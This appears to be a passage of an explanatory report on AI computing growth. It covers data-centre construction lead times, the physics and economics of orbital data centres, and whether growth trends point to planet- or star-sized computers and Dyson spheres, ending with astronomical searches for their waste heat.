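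Much of the world's AI hardware is already spread out. Epoch AI's list of large sites covered only about 26 per cent of global AI computing capacity in March 2026. The rest was mostly in smaller data centres or ones that its researchers hadn't found.

### Will longer construction times slow growth?

In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that they will. Investors don't know how much money more computation will earn, so they prefer to build in steps and check the returns before each new one. Larger steps also take longer:

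| Way to get more computation | Investment | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had roughly $15 billion worth of computing hardware in 2025, and the value of that hardware was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but the essay's adjustment for lead times moves the date to about 2035.

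Long construction times limit how fast data centres grow only if companies wait for one site to open before ordering the next. Suppose each new site is twice as large as the last and takes two years to build. A company that waits can double the size of its largest site every two years at best. If it instead orders a new site every seven months, its largest site doubles every seven months, even though construction is no faster. Long construction times then increase the amount of money at risk without slowing growth.

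So far, companies have not waited. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft raised their spending plans during 2026, and several record-sized sites are under construction. Some are also being built faster than the essay's forecast. Colossus 2 had no computing capacity at the end of February 2025, and Epoch AI expected it to reach 1.1 million H100 equivalents by July 2026, about 16 months later. Epoch AI now expects Meta's Hyperion to be finished in 2028, while the essay's date was late 2029 or 2030.

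There are some signs of a slowdown, though. In June Epoch AI expected no site to have much more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected growth to return to the trend after that, but its projected record for January 2028, 3.7 million H100 equivalents, is about 30 per cent below the fitted line. An increase in power from 1,037 megawatts in November 2026 to 2,263 in the second quarter of 2028 is a doubling about every 16 months. The essay's main prediction runs to 2035, so one year of building can't confirm or refute it. The prediction would be much more convincing if investors began to demand profits before paying for the next site.

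### The case for data centres in orbit

A satellite needs no land or grid connection. In a dawn–dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night, its solar panels are almost always in sunlight. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes Project Suncatcher, Google's plan for clusters of such satellites carrying its TPU chips. According to the paper, a panel in this orbit can receive up to eight times as much solar energy a year as one on the ground at mid-latitudes. The advantage over a panel in a sunny desert is smaller.

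Free solar power in orbit would not by itself save much money. Van Berkel estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre on the ground costs $35–60 billion to build and about $0.6 billion a year to power. Over five years, the typical life of a satellite, free electricity would save about $3 billion, or 5 to 9 per cent of the construction cost. Avoiding a wait of several years for grid power could be worth more.

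### A radiator for one megawatt

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. With no air or water to carry it away, a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it, at a rate given by the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

P = ε σ A T<sup>4</sup>

P is the power radiated, A the surface area and T the temperature in kelvin. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10<sup>−8</sup> watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity ε is the surface's output as a fraction of a perfect radiator's, and 0.9 is realistic for a good coating. At 330 kelvin (57°C), each square metre radiates 0.9 × 5.67 × 10<sup>−8</sup> × 330<sup>4</sup>, or about 605 watts. Radiating one megawatt takes about 1,650 square metres of surface, or a flat panel of about 830 square metres that radiates from both sides.

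| Radiator temperature | Heat lost per m<sup>2</sup> of surface | Two-sided panel for 1 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27°C) | 413 W | 1,210 m<sup>2</sup> |
| 330 K (57°C) | 605 W | 830 m<sup>2</sup> |
| 370 K (97°C) | 956 W | 520 m<sup>2</sup> |

Heat from the Sun and the Earth would increase the radiator area somewhat, but the radiator is still smaller than the solar array, which needs about 2,500 square metres per megawatt at van Berkel's figure of 400 watts per square metre.

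SpaceX's design for its AI1 satellite is consistent with this arithmetic. The satellite should supply 120 kilowatts of computing power on average, according to Quartz (2026), and have 110 square metres of liquid-cooled radiators, according to Notebookcheck. If both sides radiate, the radiators need to run at about 48°C. Cooling is possible in principle, but radiators add weight. Travis Beals, who leads Suncatcher, told NPR that they are among the heaviest parts of Google's first satellite (*Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space*, 2026).

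### What it would cost

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues divide the cost of launching a satellite by its power and its lifetime. A Starlink communications satellite weighs 575 kilograms, supplies about 28 kilowatts and lasts five years. The middle row below applies their method to a launch cost of about $1,000 per kilogram. The investment firm ARK Invest estimates that SpaceX's costs have fallen to that level, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure*.

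| Launch cost per kilogram | Launch cost per kilowatt per year |
|---|---|
| $3,600 (Falcon 9 price in Google's paper) | $14,700 |
| $1,000 (ARK Invest's estimate) | about $4,100 |
| $200 (possible by the mid-2030s) | $810 |

American data centres pay $570 to $3,000 for a kilowatt-year of electricity, so launch costs would have to fall well below $1,000 per kilogram for data centres in orbit to compete with most of them. Reaching $200 per kilogram would take about 180 flights a year of SpaceX's Starship, assuming that prices keep falling by 20 per cent each time the total mass launched doubles. The comparison also leaves out the cost of building the satellites, and it is based on Starlink satellites, which don't carry racks of AI chips.

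Elon Musk said in January 2026 that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. He assumes 100 kilowatts per tonne of satellite, about twice what Starlink satellites achieve. At the Starlink ratio, a gigawatt of satellites would weigh 20,000 tonnes and cost $4 billion to launch at $200 per kilogram, or $20 billion at $1,000. Beals, whose own project depends on falling costs, does not expect orbit to be cheaper within five years, which seems much more realistic.

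### Radiation and repair

Google tested its Trillium TPU in a proton beam. The chip should receive about 750 rad over five years in orbit behind good shielding. Its memory showed irregularities only after 2,000 rad, and radiation caused no permanent failure at doses up to 15,000 rad.

Temporary errors are a bigger concern. The chip made about one undetected error for every 17 rad, or roughly nine a year in orbit. At one request per second, that is about one wrong result in three million, which most users could accept. But a cluster of 10,000 chips would have an undetected error about every six minutes, and the damage might persist through a long training run. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the effect on training needs further study.

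Technicians can't replace a satellite's broken chips either. Suppose each chip breaks permanently at an average rate of once in five years. Without repairs, 63 per cent of the chips would have failed by the end of a five-year mission, and the satellite would have done 63 per cent of the work it could have done if broken chips were always replaced. Operators can launch spare chips, but they have to pay for the extra hardware and weight.

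### Can satellites train a model together?

Van Berkel compared a one-gigawatt data centre on the ground with 8,000 satellites in a cubic grid, each linked by laser to its six neighbours. With Starlink's current links of 100 gigabits per second, only 10 terabytes per second can pass between the two halves of the grid, against 28,800 in the data centre on the ground. Van Berkel calculates that training a trillion-parameter model involves about 500,000 FLOP for each byte that crosses, so the satellites could do at most 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> useful FLOP per second, 1/400 as many as the data centre on the ground.

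Much of this penalty comes from the links between satellites. Google wants 10 terabits per second per link, which would cut the penalty to about fourfold. The laser light reaching a receiver falls with the square of the distance, so Google's design puts 81 satellites in a cluster of one-kilometre radius, with neighbours only 100 to 200 metres apart. A laboratory test reached 0.8 terabits per second in each direction.

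The penalty also depends on the batch size and the model. Van Berkel assumes batches of a million tokens, and batches of 16 million would cut the traffic per FLOP 16-fold. Training a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3 would roughly cancel that gain, because it does much less arithmetic for each parameter correction the satellites must exchange. Van Berkel thinks training leading models in orbit is unlikely to be cost-effective even within ten years, but considers inference promising if each request stays on one satellite. Requests and answers are short, so they also need little bandwidth to and from the ground.

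### What had flown by December 2026

The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100 in November 2025 and used it to run a Google model. Google launched its first Suncatcher satellite on 1 October 2026. According to *Google's first orbital data center is in orbit* (Lemire, 2026), the satellite is the size of a refrigerator and carries four TPUs, with about one kilowatt of solar power. It can run the TPUs for only 15 minutes at a time before they need to cool. Beals (2026) announced the satellite's first AI response at the end of October in *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*. Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test the links between them.

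SpaceX had not flown an AI1 satellite. It planned to launch in 2027 with a 72-GPU Nvidia system, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit*. The company had not publicly named a customer or said how many satellites the first launch would carry, according to Channel Insider's *SpaceXAI and Nvidia Take AI Into Orbit*.

The long-term plans are much larger. Blue Origin has applied to launch 51,600 satellites, and SpaceX has applied to launch up to a million, which would supply 120 gigawatts, according to Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026). Matching New Carlisle's present IT power would take about 8,600 AI1 satellites. If each satellite lasted five years, a fleet of a million would need about 550 replacements a day, and the old ones would burn up in the atmosphere. Van Berkel cites a simulation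 in which 10,000 tonnes of satellites re-entering each year warmed parts of the upper atmosphere by 1.5°C. Musk has proposed launching a million tonnes a year, 100 times the mass in that simulation.

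## Do the trends imply computers the size of planets or star systems?

Known physics allows computers as large as a planet, and swarms of them around a star, but past trends do not imply that anyone will build them. Building them would require demand for computation to keep growing for centuries after chips stopped becoming more efficient. Astronomers have looked around other stars for the heat that such machines would give off and have not confirmed any.

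### The argument from endless growth

The case for star-sized computers has four steps:

1. Demand for computation has no ceiling.
2. The amount of computation that one joule can do has a ceiling.
3. Once machines reach it, more computation per second takes more power, and more matter to build the machines.
4. The Sun gives off far more power than anything else in the solar system, so growth continues until machines surround it and use all its light.

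The physicist Freeman Dyson, in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), made a similar argument about population and industry. At 1 per cent growth a year, both would expand a trillionfold in about 3,000 years. The matter in Jupiter could form a shell two to three metres thick at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun. Taking the planet apart would require as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years. Dyson expected intelligent species to build something like this because of "Malthusian pressures", which arise when a population grows until it runs short of resources. But he wrote of our own solar system, "I do not argue that this is what will happen". In 2008 he called the idea "a little joke", according to Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022).

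A rigid shell around a star would be unstable, so later authors usually imagine a swarm of separate satellites. Astronomers call both versions Dyson spheres.

In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, the futures researcher Anders Sandberg (1999) applied the growth argument to computers. He argued that parts of a civilisation compete for energy, memory and attention, and that those that expand create new demands, which lead to further expansion. Sandberg concluded that information processing would grow exponentially until it reached the limits of physics and technology, or until the pattern of growth changed. The second possibility is important because the argument does not rule it out.

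### What the Sun could power, and how soon

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts. At 300 kelvin, the Landauer limit (the least heat released by erasing one bit) is 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the rate at which a machine using all the Sun's output could erase bits:

3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>47</sup> bits per second

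Today's chips would do much less computation with the same power. At the efficiency of Nvidia's Rubin system, the Sun could power about 5 × 10<sup>39</sup> 4-bit FLOP per second.

The IEA's projections for 2030 imply that data centres' electricity use will grow by about 15 per cent a year. If that rate never changed, data centres would need the Sun's entire output in about 260 years. They used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. The Sun's output is 7 × 10<sup>15</sup> times as large, so their use would have to double about 53 times, and at 15 per cent a year each doubling takes about five years.

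| Data centres would use as much power as | Doublings from 2025 | Years at one doubling every five years | Years at 1% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole world uses today | 8.4 | 42 | 590 |
| all the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 21.6 | 108 | 1,500 |
| the Sun gives off | 52.6 | 263 | 3,700 |

The calculation only shows what would happen if doubling continued at a steady rate, which would eventually take any quantity past any finite number. It gives no reason to expect that, and the rate has not been steady in the recent past. Data centres' electricity use rose by only 6 per cent between 2010 and 2018, and at that pace 53 doublings would take about 5,000 years.

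The electricity would also become unaffordable early on. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity data centres used in 2025 cost about $50 billion, or 0.04 per cent of the world's income. If the price stayed the same, electricity use doubled every five years and the economy grew by 3 per cent a year, the bill would exceed the world's whole income after about 70 years. For the growth to continue, energy would have to become far cheaper or the economy would have to grow much faster. Waste heat is another obstacle, because a planet whose computers gave off as much heat as it received in sunlight would be too hot to live on. Most of the machines would therefore have to be in space well before the end of the second row.

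The starting point is also tiny. Even SpaceX's proposed million satellites would use only about 3 × 10<sup>−16</sup> of what the Sun gives off.

### A solid computer the size of a planet

Sandberg sketched three designs to show what known physics might permit. The first, Zeus, is a "Jupiter brain", enthusiasts' name for a planet-sized computer. It is a nearly solid, diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth.

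Gravity limits the size of a computer. The pressure at the centre of a uniform sphere grows with the square of its radius, and beyond a radius of about 9,760 kilometres the pressure would crush the chemical bonds in diamond. A less dense structure could be larger, but signals would then take longer to cross it.

Heat sets a tighter limit. A sphere's volume grows with the cube of its radius, but the surface that radiates heat grows only with the square. If every cubic metre gives off P watts and the surface must stay below a temperature T, the largest possible radius is:

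r = 3σT<sup>4</sup> / P

Here σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. At a maximum temperature of 1,000 kelvin and a power density of one watt per cubic metre, the radius can be at most 170 kilometres. A rack of AI chips gives off 120 kilowatts in about two cubic metres. A ball packed that densely and cooled only by its own surface could have a radius of at most about 3 metres.

Zeus avoids this problem by erasing almost no bits. At a temperature of 4 kelvin it can radiate only 10 gigawatts, less than a fifth of what data centres use now. That is enough for 2.6 × 10<sup>32</sup> erasures per second, but Sandberg credits Zeus with up to 10<sup>49</sup> operations per second, so at most one operation in 40 million billion could erase a bit. The design depends completely on reversible computing, which so far has saved about 30 per cent of a small test chip's energy.

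Light takes about 0.04 seconds to travel between two typical points on Zeus's surface. That is within the range of delays in a human brain, which *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* puts at a few milliseconds to about 100 milliseconds. But Zeus's circuits switch every trillionth of a second, so a signal would take some 40 billion steps to reach a distant part, and most computation would have to be local. Sandberg puts the processors in a layer little more than a kilometre thick at the surface and fills the interior with the connections between them.

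The futurist Robert Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, dismissed Jupiter brains as obsolete. He argued that an object of that size would melt if it used all of a star's power, and that pumping coolant through it would waste most of the energy. The first objection is right, since a sphere as large as Jupiter that radiated the Sun's full output would have a surface temperature of about 18,000 kelvin, three times the Sun's. But this objection applies only to machines that need that much power, and Zeus does not.

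### A swarm around a star

Sandberg's second design, Uranos, spreads its computers around a Sun-like star at the Earth's distance from the Sun. Uranos has so much surface area that cooling is easy, and it can use the star's light.

| | Zeus | Uranos |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | solid sphere | swarm of satellites |
| Power available (watts) | 10<sup>10</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Bits erased per second | 2.6 × 10<sup>32</sup> | 7.9 × 10<sup>45</sup> |
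| Operations per second, at most | 10<sup>49</sup> | 10<sup>51</sup> |
| Typical signal delay | 0.04 seconds | 660 seconds |

The power figure for Uranos seems to be a mistake. Sandberg assumes that 30 per cent of the starlight becomes useful work, which would be 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts. At that power, Uranos could perform about 3 × 10<sup>46</sup> erasures per second, roughly a quarter of the simple estimate at 300 kelvin. This is lower because only part of the light does useful work and because satellites at that distance would run at about 395 kelvin, where erasing a bit takes more energy.

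The supply of matter also limits Uranos. Apart from hydrogen and helium, the solar system outside the Sun contains about 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> kilograms, or 28 times the mass of the Earth. Sandberg reserves 1 per cent of it for collecting energy.

The third design, Chronos, shows how implausible such sketches can be. It packs about 250,000 times the Sun's mass into a ball of quark matter with a radius of 100 kilometres. That much mass normally forms a black hole if squeezed inside a radius of about 740,000 kilometres. Sandberg relies on rotation to prevent the collapse, which is very hard to believe when the ball's radius is thousands of times smaller than that.

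### Do nested shells help?

Bradbury proposed nesting several Dyson spheres inside one another like Russian dolls, a design he called a Matrioshka brain. The innermost shell of computers runs on starlight and gives off waste heat. The next shell out runs on that heat and gives off its own at a lower temperature, and so on. According to *Reversible computing & MBrains*, a message from an online discussion of the idea, each shell orbits as close to the star as its materials can stand. Cooler shells need more and more radiator material, and none can be colder than the background radiation of space, now about 3 kelvin.

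The astronomer Jason Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, calculated what the extra shells would add. For computers at the Landauer limit, they add nothing. If L is the star's power, T<sub>*</sub> its surface temperature and T the temperature of a single shell, the shell can erase bits at a rate of:

r = (4/3) × (L / k ln 2) × (1/T − 1/T<sub>*</sub>)

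The factor of 4/3 arises because radiation carries more entropy per joule than ordinary heat flow. For the Sun and a shell at 300 kelvin, r is 1.7 × 10<sup>47</sup> bits per second, slightly more than the simple division gave.

If a second shell, at temperature T<sub>1</sub>, sits inside the first, the inner shell's rate is proportional to 1/T<sub>1</sub> − 1/T<sub>*</sub>, and the outer shell's to 1/T − 1/T<sub>1</sub>. T<sub>1</sub> cancels out when the two are added, so the total is the same as before, and the inner shell only does computation that the outer one could have done. If the engines that turn light into work are imperfect, the inner shell makes the total smaller.

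The answer changes if computers use far more energy per operation than the Landauer limit, as all present ones do. That energy depends on the design of the chip and hardly at all on the temperature of its surroundings, so the amount of computation depends on how much work the shells can extract. A shell at temperature T<sub>2</sub>, heated by one at T<sub>1</sub>, can extract a fraction 1 − T<sub>2</sub>/T<sub>1</sub> of the power passing through. The work turns into heat inside the shell, so all the energy still flows outwards and the next shell can use it. Wright's example has five shells around a star with a surface temperature of 6,000 kelvin. The radii below are for the Sun, in multiples of the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

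| Shell temperature | Radius | Work extracted, as a share of the star's power |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| 300 K | 1.7 | 0.70 |
| 100 K | 15 | 0.67 |
| 30 K | 170 | 0.70 |
| 10 K | 1,500 | 0.67 |

Together the shells do about 3.6 times as much work as the star's output would allow if each joule could be used only once. Infinitely many shells between the same temperatures would raise the figure to 5.4. Bradbury's design therefore makes sense for inefficient computers but loses its purpose as they approach the physical limit. The growth argument, however, assumes they have already reached that limit.

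The outer shells would also need a huge amount of material. All 28 Earth masses of the solar system's heavier elements would cover the coldest shell to a thickness of only about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, leaving none for the other four shells.

Wright found that, for a single shell, the rate of computation at the Landauer limit grows only with the fourth root of the shell's mass, so doubling the rate takes 16 times the mass. Builders with too little material to catch most of the star's light would do best to put it as close to the star as the machines could survive. Even someone who wanted as much computation as possible would have good reason to stop at a small, hot swarm.

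### Smaller machines, or later ones

Some authors accept that civilisations will want enormous amounts of computation but expect them to get it without building computers the size of planets or star systems. In 2012 the futurist John Smart proposed the transcension hypothesis, which holds that all sufficiently advanced civilisations move into what Smart calls "inner space", using ever smaller, denser and more efficient machines until they reach something like a black hole. Black Science Fiction Society's *The Transcension Hypothesis* quotes the central passage. Smart also predicted that planets with signs of life should be rarer in an inner ring of the galaxy, where older civilisations have already left, and astronomers could test this.

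The history of miniaturisation gives no reason to expect computers to keep shrinking until they become black holes. Their parts have shrunk enormously, but the largest AI data centre now has nearly 7,000 times as much power for its computers as ENIAC drew. Packing parts more densely also makes heat harder to remove. Sandberg considers a molecular computer that holds a trillion bits per cubic centimetre and switches each one 10<sup>15</sup> times a second. Even at the Landauer limit, it would give off almost 3 million watts per cubic centimetre and vaporise unless nearly all its operations were reversible.

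A different proposal is to wait. The aestivation hypothesis, named after the way some animals sleep through hot summers, comes from Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. They wanted to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the universe seems old and large enough for many civilisations and yet we see none. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature.
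2. The background radiation of space is cooling as the universe expands, from about 3 kelvin now to a minimum of about 3 × 10<sup>−30</sup> kelvin in 1.4 trillion years.
3. A joule saved until then could therefore erase about 10<sup>30</sup> times as many bits.
4. A patient civilisation would gather resources early, shut down almost everything and wait, so it would be nearly invisible today.

The hypothesis also assumes that some civilisations matured long before ours, spread over large volumes of space, kept control of them against rivals and solved their internal disagreements. Sandberg and colleagues argue that reversible computing doesn't remove the reason to wait, because correcting errors and creating blank memory still require erasing information.

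Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that the physics doesn't support waiting. (Bennett showed in 1973 how a reversible computer could clear its memory.) Erasing a bit means moving its entropy somewhere else. The entropy can go into the background radiation or into any system that is not yet in equilibrium, and today's universe contains many such systems.

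Suppose one kilogram of water is at 87°C and another is at 7°C. An ideal engine running between them can power a device that erases bits and moves the entropy into the cooler water. By the time both reach 47°C, the device can have erased about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> bits. That number depends only on the water. It is the same whether the sky is at 3 kelvin or a billionth of a kelvin, so waiting for the sky to cool would not increase it.

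Bennett and colleagues argue that waiting is worthwhile only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought it to a single temperature. The remaining temperature difference between the matter and the cooling sky then becomes more valuable with time, as Sandberg and colleagues claimed. Until then, a civilisation should collect matter before it cools or burns without doing useful work. The reply is convincing on the thermodynamics, though both sides use simplified models of the distant future. It also removes the main reason for expecting advanced civilisations to be invisible.

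### Where the growth argument is weakest

The assumption of endless demand has the least evidence. Computing's share of US GDP fell after 2000 while prices kept falling. AI agents might delay saturation for a long time, but 53 doublings is a factor of several million billion, and no market's history could justify extrapolating that far. Dyson's version of the assumption relied on population growth, which has slowed much since he wrote. Sandberg's relies on competition, which could keep demand rising even if nobody became better off. But rivals can also agree on limits or run out of money.

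Reversible computing could make planet-sized computers more likely and star-sized ones less likely. If machines can avoid most erasures, more computation doesn't require proportionally more power, so there is less reason to surround a star. It still requires more devices, because each one can take only so many steps a second. Matter rather than energy would then limit growth, and the best machines might be cold and far from any star.

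Signal delay limits what a large machine can do as a single computer, though not the total amount of computation it can do. In a swarm like Uranos, corrections would take 11 minutes to travel between two typical points, whereas a million H100 chips in one place could finish a whole training step in about a quarter of a second. Bradbury conceded in a message of December 1999, *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail*, that "getting larger has diminishing returns on investment". Sandberg's answer is to arrange a mind in layers, with fast local parts doing most of the computation and slow, widely spread parts directing them. A swarm could also handle billions of separate tasks as many computers spread across a star system, much as computers are now spread across the Earth.

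Finally, a civilisation that captured a star's light might use it for things other than computing. Dyson imagined a habitat, and Wright also considers industry, ecosystems and powerful radio beacons. So even if total energy use kept growing until it reached the Sun's output, computers might use only a small part of it.

### Searching for waste heat

A Dyson sphere would have to radiate away the energy it absorbs, whatever its purpose. A sphere at about 300 kelvin would glow mostly in the infrared, at a wavelength near 10 micrometres. A partial swarm would let some starlight through, so astronomers look for stars that are brighter in the infrared than expected for their type.

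But dust does the same thing. In 1966 Carl Sagan and Russell Walker calculated that telescopes of the time could detect Dyson spheres up to 1,000 parsecs (about 3,300 light years) away, but warned that natural objects might look similar, according to Centauri Dreams. The IRAS satellite, launched in 1983, then found about a million infrared sources. OpenMind reports that Dyson later said the search had failed because natural sources were so common.

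Richard Carrigan published the first thorough search of the IRAS data for Dyson spheres in 2009. He started with 250,000 sources from 96 per cent of the sky and looked for spectra that matched a sphere between 100 and 600 kelvin. IRAS could detect a sphere as luminous as the Sun up to 300 parsecs away, a region with about a million Sun-like stars. Seventeen ambiguous candidates remained, according to Centauri Dreams' *Searching for Dyson Spheres* (2008). Even if all seventeen were real, there would be about one for every 60,000 Sun-like stars in that region.

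In 2015, Roger Griffith and colleagues used data from the WISE satellite to search about 100,000 galaxies for signs of galaxy-wide technology. They found no galaxy in which technology could be turning more than 85 per cent of the starlight into mid-infrared heat.

The best-known recent search is *Project Hephaistos*, by Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024). They combined survey data from Gaia, 2MASS and WISE for about five million objects and rejected those with likely natural explanations, leaving seven candidates. All seven are M-dwarfs, small and dim red stars that rarely have so much warm dust.

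The list of candidates has since changed, and *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) re-examined nine candidates. It tested whether the infrared light came from each star by comparing the star's position with the centre of the infrared glow and by checking older images and radio data. A mismatch suggests that a distant, dusty galaxy lies almost directly behind the star.

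| Candidates | Evidence of a background object |
|---|---|
| B, C | significant |
| A | suggestive |
| H, J | marginal |
| D, E, F, I | no obvious signs |

A fainter galaxy may still lie behind any of the four candidates without obvious signs of contamination, so they should not be considered probable Dyson spheres. The study recommends dedicated observations. Among five million objects, a few chance alignments are unsurprising. Excess infrared light alone could not confirm a Dyson sphere, as Dyson recognised from the start. Astronomers would also need some other trace of technology.

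The searches show that complete, warm Dyson spheres are rare or absent around nearby Sun-like stars, but they provide much less evidence about other designs. Wright's small, hot swarms could be hotter than 600 kelvin, the upper limit of Carrigan's search. A shell at 10 kelvin would be far too cold for that search to detect, and Zeus, with its 10 gigawatts at 4 kelvin, would be undetectable. A sphere could also send its energy away in a narrow beam. By Wright's formulas, an ideal one at the Earth's distance from the Sun would then be at about 160 kelvin instead of 395 and give off only 3 per cent of the star's power as heat.

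An absence of Dyson spheres is also only weak evidence about our own future. If technological civilisations were common and most of them eventually built Dyson spheres, the searches should have found some. Finding none suggests that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but we can't tell which. Civilisations may rarely want so much energy, or there may be no others nearby.
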